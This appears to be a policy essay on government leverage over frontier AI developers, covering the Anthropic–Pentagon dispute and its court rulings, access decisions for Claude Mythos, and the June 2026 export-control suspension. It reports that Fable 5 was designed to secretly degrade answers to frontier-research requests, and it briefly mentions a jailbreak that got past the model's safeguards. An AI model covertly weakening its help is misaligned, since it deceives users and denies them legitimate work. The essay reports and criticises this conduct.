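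Frontier models that can break into computer networks are dangerous, which makes them more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*. But the bargain in *Monsanto*, where a company submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its product, fits less well when a developer only uses a model internally and isn't asking for permission to sell it. A law that made the developer publish the model's training recipe would be open to challenge, while requiring it to describe the model to officials in confidence would be much safer legally because the secret would keep its value.

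### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Secrecy about weights is easy to defend, because a thief gets the model without paying to train it and nobody can undo the theft. Details of what a model can do may also help attackers, for example in choosing which software to search for flaws. California's legislators said they made internal-use assessments confidential because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

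Secrecy also encourages investment, because few investors would fund an expensive search for better methods if rivals could read the results at once. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected on these grounds to a draft of the EU code. It proposed removing requirements to reveal trade secrets, such as how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and what happens at each stage of training.

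These arguments justify hiding how a model is built much better than they justify hiding its existence, capabilities or compute use. A regulator can learn those facts without learning how to build the model. Forethought recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and their use of compute while guarding the systems themselves, even against senior executives. Disclosure still carries a risk, because rivals who learn that a method works may know where to look. The risk is smaller if only officials are told, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires those who receive model documentation to protect trade secrets, as Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

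Confidential disclosure shares a secret with only a slightly larger group. Officials may leak it, lack the skill to understand it, or find it useful to keep it secret. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know, so most legislators will never see the summaries. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is strongest when information reaches people who can act on it, but very few of them see the reports on internal use.

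Whistleblowers can correct a false or incomplete summary. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and share the complaints with their officers and directors every quarter, though they may withhold a complaint from an officer or director accused in it. If an employee shows in court that illegal retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

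SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A researcher outside the safety teams can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a crime or a breach of SB 53. But neither law would clearly protect that researcher for telling the attorney general that executives were quietly using an unreleased model to gain influence over a government by dangerous but legal means. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a journalist.

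The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general employment law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU code lists a promise not to retaliate among its examples of a healthy risk culture. All of these protections work only if an employee knows what is happening and is willing to report it, which becomes less likely as AI takes over the work.

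## Governments that depend on an AI supplier

A government that uses a developer's AI models in its own work needs the developer to keep supplying them, and the developer may be able to ask for something in return. Officials who only regulate the developer don't depend on it in this way, and can manage with a rough idea of what its models do.

### When buying turns into dependence

Under Emerson's rule, one side's power equals the other side's dependence. An AI supplier therefore has more power over a government when the service is essential, the substitutes are worse, switching is slow, and the government cannot inspect the system or run it itself. These conditions are a better guide to the supplier's power than the size of the contract.

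A service is essential if some function of government would stop, or get much worse, without it. A military command that uses a model to sort intelligence during a war might depend on it in this sense, but a ministry that uses the same model to tidy up press releases doesn't, however much it pays.

Switching takes time because the buyer has to repeat its security tests, rewrite instructions that staff tuned to the old model, and find every place where someone uses it. The last task can be hard. The US Department of Health and Human Services apparently did not yet know what relied on Anthropic's Claude when it was preparing to disable the model in March 2026. It told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

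A government that reaches a model over the internet can lose access in minutes. If it has a copy on computers that it or its contractors control, it will still have a working model after a dispute with the supplier, though it will miss the next version. Checking what a model will refuse to do is difficult, because nobody can read its weights and list every refusal, and tests reveal a refusal only in situations the testers thought of.

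### A bargaining example

Suppose that the best system is worth 100 to a government, the next best is worth 60, and switching would reduce that 60 by 15. If talks with the best system's supplier fail, the government ends up with 60 − 15 = 45. It has 55 at stake, so it should accept any demand that leaves it with more than 45. If the two sides split the 55 equally, the supplier gets concessions worth 27.5.

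Suppose instead that a rival's system is worth 95 and switching costs 5. The government would get 90 by switching, so a deal with its current supplier is worth only 10 more. If they split that equally, the supplier gets 5. It has lost more than four-fifths of its leverage, although its system is as good as before.

In general, if $V$ is the value of the best system, $A$ the value of the alternative, $s$ the cost of switching and $\beta$ the supplier's share of what is at stake, the concessions are worth

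$$L=\beta\,(V-A+s)$$

This result assumes that both sides know the numbers and can express everything, including military risk, on one scale. It also assumes that the ordinary price just covers the supplier's costs, so the supplier loses nothing if talks fail. The equal split requires the two sides to be equally patient and skilled. Finally, the concession must be something they can divide, like money. A rule against using a model for a certain purpose is harder to divide, and if the supplier will not give it up at any price, the two sides may not reach a deal even when both would be worse off without one.

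The example also assumes that neither side can hurt the other except by walking away, which is a strange thing to assume about a government. Suppose officials can inflict a loss of $P$ on the supplier if talks fail, at no cost to themselves. An agreement is now worth $55+P$ to the two sides together, because it also spares the supplier that loss. The supplier gets half, but it needs $P$ of this just to return to where it started, so its concessions are worth

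$$\frac{55+P}{2}-P=\frac{55-P}{2}$$

A government threat worth 55 cancels the supplier's leverage, and if the threat is larger, the supplier makes concessions. When a rival offers a system worth 95, a threat worth 10 is enough to cancel the leverage. But the supplier has to believe the threat, and a court may stop officials from carrying it out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over this kind of indivisible rule. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025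 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The military used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

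In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

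An operation abroad worsened the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted press articles to the court that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. By the Pentagon's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software contractor. Officials began to doubt that they could rely on the model in combat. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record contains no sign that the company tried to stop it.

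On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires, to get Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

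The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media. He barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence, and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

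The demand for continued service makes sense in terms of the bargaining example. Treat the 100 and the 60 as the value of a year's service, and suppose that a replacement takes six months to install. The result depends on what the supplier can do in those six months:

| If talks fail, the old supplier | Government's value over the year | At stake | Supplier's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off service at once | 0 + 30 − 15 = 15 | 85 | 42.5 |
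| Keeps serving for six months | 50 + 30 − 15 = 65 | 35 | 17.5 |

A guaranteed phase-out removes more than half of the supplier's leverage. Evidence that the government did not rebut showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, or see what users asked it. Its actual position was therefore weaker than the one in the first row, though it could have withheld help and future models.

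The Pentagon found replacements for Anthropic almost immediately. xAI agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions, according to Lawfare. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work the day after the designation and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. But in the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite Pentagon policy. In July, OpenAI stated that its Pentagon contracts allowed no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either OpenAI had won firmer terms by then, or its statement described the same limits without mentioning the conditions.

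The move took about seven months. In September, shortly after the 180 days ran out, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work. During the transition, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbade weapons development, although RedState's account of the litigation lists this among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

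### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the two laws have separate routes for review. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott, and that the government had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it.

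Lin also concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The entire official rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, even though Anthropic was supposedly a suspected saboteur. The Northern District of California struck down that designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the boycott. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

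The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which on 8 April declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

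On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that this amounts to manipulating how it functions, and that the company's good intentions make no difference. The court also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation.

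Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress wrote it to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

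The laws define risk in different words, so the courts could reach different results on that question. But they also disagreed about motive and gave different weight to the same technical facts. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, but the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updated versions. The majority also cited refusals that government users had already encountered. The best-known example in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

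Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This is a problem for the majority's view, because OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals make a developer a supply chain risk, every frontier developer is one, and officials can choose which to designate.

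Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018; three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott.

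### Who had leverage over whom

The administration's supporters see a private company trying to constrain an elected government. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compares Anthropic to a jet maker that sells the military a plane with a list of things it may not bomb. The comparison has some force, since nobody elected Amodei, and a refusal trained into a model can stop an officer in a way that a contract clause cannot. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. A company that could approve or reject operations by phone would have a lot of power over an army.

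But even the Examiner accepts that Anthropic may decide whether to sell and to whom. Lin found no evidence that the company sought control over operations beyond its usage terms, which the Pentagon had worked under without complaint. Anthropic also offered to help its customer leave, which a supplier trying to exploit dependence would have no reason to do.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, disagrees, arguing that the Pentagon wanted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. The boycott is the best evidence for this. Fear that Claude would fail in combat would be a good reason to remove it from weapons systems, but not to stop a caterer on a military base from using it for accounts. The evidence is more mixed on the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, because a buyer who wants a tool without restrictions may reasonably reject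 one that has them, and two appeals judges accepted that this was the reason.

The boycott was also a much stronger threat than the loss of the contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter on average, which is about a quarter of one per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. In terms of the bargaining example, the boycott made $P$ large, and Lin's injunction made it much smaller within a month. Anthropic could hold out partly because it had a court's protection, which a supplier in a country with weaker courts could not count on.

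The Pentagon's limited dependence on Anthropic explains the outcome better than either side's account of the other's motives. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he "had many other vendors to choose from", and he was right. Anthropic kept its two limits only by losing the Pentagon as a customer. The six-month demand and the wartime use show that the Pentagon did depend on Claude for a while, but it could keep using the model until that dependence ended because nobody could switch it off.

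Whether the Pentagon could replace Anthropic depended on rival developers' terms as well as the quality of their models. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon could not have avoided them by switching suppliers, however good the other models were. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so personally, and xAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms was enough to prevent a united refusal.

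The government behaved differently when it had no good substitute. In early April, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, with unmatched hacking ability. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president had vowed to stop doing business with the company, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. The Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". These events fit the bargaining example well, but they are weak evidence of leverage, because Anthropic was giving national security customers free resources and is not known to have won anything from the Pentagon in return.

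### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier once decided whether a military operation could go ahead as planned. Elon Musk's SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet network. Ukraine began using it within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its troops came to rely on it at the front. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones that communicated through Starlink. The network was not active there, and Musk refused an urgent request to activate it. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had turned off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this.

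| | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How essential | Useful enough to keep through a war | Basic communications at the front |
| Substitutes | Several, within days | Nothing comparable at that scale |
| Time to switch | About seven months | No realistic date |
| Who could stop the service | Not Anthropic, once it had supplied a model | SpaceX, region by region |
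| Buyer's authority over the supplier | Extensive, subject to the courts | None |

Ukraine met all four conditions for dependence and could not punish SpaceX, so Musk's refusal settled the matter that day, but not for long. Ukrainian drones attacked the harbour at Sevastopol on 29 October. In 2023 the Pentagon contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. This made the Pentagon, which has far more authority over SpaceX than Ukraine does, an intermediary between the company and the Ukrainian army.

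Musk's company now also owns xAI, which accepted the kind of unrestricted Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the customer's power explains the change. Still, a supplier's treatment of a superpower doesn't show how it would treat a smaller customer.

### States without a frontier developer

Most governments are closer to Ukraine's position than to the Pentagon's. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so any other state that wants the best systems has to buy them abroad. It may have several closely matched American suppliers, whose rivalry protects the state from any one company, much as it protected the Pentagon. But these suppliers are all subject to the US government. If that government restricts exports, as it did for Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, a state that has contracts with three of them may lose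 access to all three at once.

A government can instead use an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. The best of these come mostly from China, and Anthropic estimates that it is six to twelve months ahead of the large Chinese developers, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). A lag of that size hardly matters for translating documents or answering tax questions, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

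In a variation on the bargaining example, suppose the best American system is worth 100 to a ministry, an open-weight model is worth 70, and switching to the open model later would lose the ministry 10. If talks fail, the ministry has 60, so 40 is at stake, and under an equal split it concedes 20. That leaves it with 80, which is still more than the 70 it would get by using the open model from the start.

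Now let $q$ be the chance that a foreign government orders a cut-off. If the ministry has time to switch properly, it still gets 60, and the American system is worth on average

$$80(1-q)+60q=80-20q$$

which beats 70 unless a cut-off is more likely than not. But if the order comes in the middle of a cyberattack and leaves the ministry with only 10, the average is $80-70q$, and the open model is the better choice once $q$ exceeds one in seven. The same state could therefore sensibly rent an American model for its tax office and run a weaker one in its emergency services. Keeping a second system ready would soften the choice, at a price.

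A government that uses open weights is not fully independent either. It still needs chips, which American export controls can block, and it has to trust what a foreign developer trained into the model. The D.C. Circuit's worry that a system might "fail to engage" when needed applies at least as strongly to a model from a potential adversary. Running the model locally prevents a remote shutdown but does not reveal what the model will refuse to do.

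Some of these states have leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The European Union can fine developers that sell in its large market. OpenAI lists Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency among its partners in cyber defence. This may get them help earlier than others, but a partnership with an American company still depends on American permission. A small country with no chip industry and few customers has little leverage.

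Such a country also has little say over the terms under which others use the same system. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covered Americans, while its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A foreign government could buy Claude for its ministries and still have no contractual protection against an American agency using Claude to study that government's citizens.

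## Who decides who may use the strongest models

The power to allocate access to an AI model is the power to decide who may use it, for what and on what terms. This power is separate from ownership. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's two strongest models, and customers who had no dispute with the company lost access. Anthropic owned both models throughout and their weights stayed where they were, but for 18 days it needed the Commerce Department's permission to let any foreigner use them. A developer that publishes its model's weights may also keep legal rights in them, but it can no longer choose who uses them.

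Let $D$ be the set of users the developer is willing to serve and $S$ the set the state permits. The people who can actually use the model are those in both:

$$U=D\cap S$$

A user gets access only if both the developer and the government allow it. A government that has only a veto can remove users from $S$ but cannot add any to $D$. To get the model to a user outside $D$, it has to persuade or compel the developer to serve that user, or take the weights.

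### How Anthropic chose the users of Mythos

In April 2026, no American official had to approve who used a new model, so Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and maintainers of open-source programs could apply. Partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

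All of the first users were American, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), and foreign governments and businesses soon clamoured for access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had not covered enough of the power, water, healthcare and communications industries. It chose new partners whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

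That made about 200 organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best cyber tools, so it was serving at most 0.2% of them. Its test also works better for preventing catastrophes than for protecting political rivals. An opposition party or a newspaper would rarely pass, because hardly anyone else depends on its software. Yet its stolen messages could be very useful to someone trying to take power. Such organisations would benefit indirectly when partners fixed flaws in the browsers and operating systems that everybody uses.

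Those left out had a weaker alternative. In April OpenAI offered a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of defenders it had vetted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic later widened access to its own models in stages. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but they can't give the model instructions themselves. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join.

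### Whether the White House blocked an expansion

At the end of April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* described the plan as rejected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites Bloomberg's confirmation of the story, uses "opposed", which is more accurate because the source was an anonymous official and there is no record of a formal order.

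The official's reasons were the risk of misuse and the possibility that Anthropic did not have enough compute to serve more users without slowing service to the government, including the National Security Agency (NSA). So the government, as a customer, had an interest in keeping the list of users short. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that compute was not a constraint and that the two sides were still discussing new users (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

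The expansion went ahead five weeks later, with about twice as many new organisations as Anthropic had first planned. Herrera and Nolan report that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and that the company later told them it had added about 50 more. So the White House had at most delayed the expansion, but it had also begun to vet Anthropic's customers, though no law required the company to submit their names.

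One of the later additions was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in press reports denied any such link. Anthropic cut off the telecoms company at the government's request. The White House said officials had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had acted without any such threat.

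### Limits that users could not see

Public release does not guarantee everyone the same model. Fable 5 openly passed requests about hacking, distillation and some other subjects to an older model. According to the original documentation, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It might do this by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Stimson Center confuses these two safeguards when it describes a secret switch to an older model for distillation requests.

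Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one in 1,000 organisations, but those organisations would include the ones trying to catch up with Anthropic. In Cotra's scenario, a follower falls much less far behind if it can use the leader's model to speed up its own research, and the limits would have made the model less useful for that research. Because the limits were hidden, a researcher might also have abandoned a good idea after getting a subtly bad answer, whereas after a refusal they could have tried another model.

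Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised within about a day, and by 11 June Fable 5 was visibly passing requests for help with frontier research to an Opus model. Anthropic no longer hid the restriction, but it remained in place, so Howard's complaint about unequal access still applied.

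### The case for a short list, and the case against

Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders time to fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar model. In April, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary, though he later objected to the hidden limits on Fable 5.

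Each extra user adds some risk. If each of $n$ organisations has an independent chance $p$ of misusing the model or letting an attacker reach it, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000, this is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and over 99% for 5,000. However, a short list does not guarantee security. According to The Next Web, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

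A developer can reduce $p$ instead of $n$. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a suggested fix can do much less harm. Providing only fixes lets many more people benefit from the model, but the developer still controls which tasks they can use it for.

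The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and gains very little time, because it expects an equivalent of Mythos to be freely available within a year. It would rather see the money and attention go to faster patching and stronger infrastructure, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

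Restriction and resilience can partly be combined, as when Anthropic gave its partners credits to find flaws and donated money to open-source security groups. The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. Only a small share of reported open-source flaws have known fixes, which suggests that much of the delay was wasted where volunteers maintain the software. The delay was more useful to organisations with paid staff, such as Mozilla.

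### The export-control case, from 2 June to 30 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, lets the director of the NSA designate models with advanced hacking abilities as "covered frontier models". It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

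On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

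On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

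The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the jailbreak gave users something like a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after two weeks of tests, reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but the government has not published any evidence that contradicts them.

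On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while the public still had no access to the safer version. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

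On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, significant compute for testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also continued to coordinate with officials on which other partners could use Mythos 5, although the order no longer required this.

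Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That is very close to the preclearance that the president had declined to authorise in his order four weeks earlier. Officials had also complained that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order, but on 12 June they still had seven weeks to design the framework Anthropic was supposed to follow.

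### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the powers that Lutnick used. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose such a requirement by sending one company an "is informed" letter, without public notice or comment. It had often sent these letters to stop companies from selling chip technology to particular Chinese buyers.

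Lawyers called the Anthropic letter novel for three main reasons. First, earlier rules had covered chips and, briefly, model weights, but never the model itself. Second, the department treated use over the internet as an export, although it had advised in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally isn't one. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Third, a rule about military intelligence in a few countries does not obviously justify a ban that also applies to people with no connection to it, such as a Canadian accountant.

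In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) still found the authority plausible on its face. He explains that weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem. The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they help people develop cyber weapons. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

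*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that officials who believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous abilities should stop the export first and argue about the technical details later. The need to act quickly was a good reason for a temporary order, but a weaker reason for such a broad one. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the order lasted only 18 days, leaving a court very little time to test that argument.

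### What else the state could compel

Export controls are a veto. Other American laws might let officials add users to the list, or take control of the model altogether.

| Power | What officials could compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | A developer serves the government before its other customers | Written for goods and services the company already sells |
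| Defense Production Act, surveys | A developer answers questions about its models, compute and security | Gives officials information, not access |
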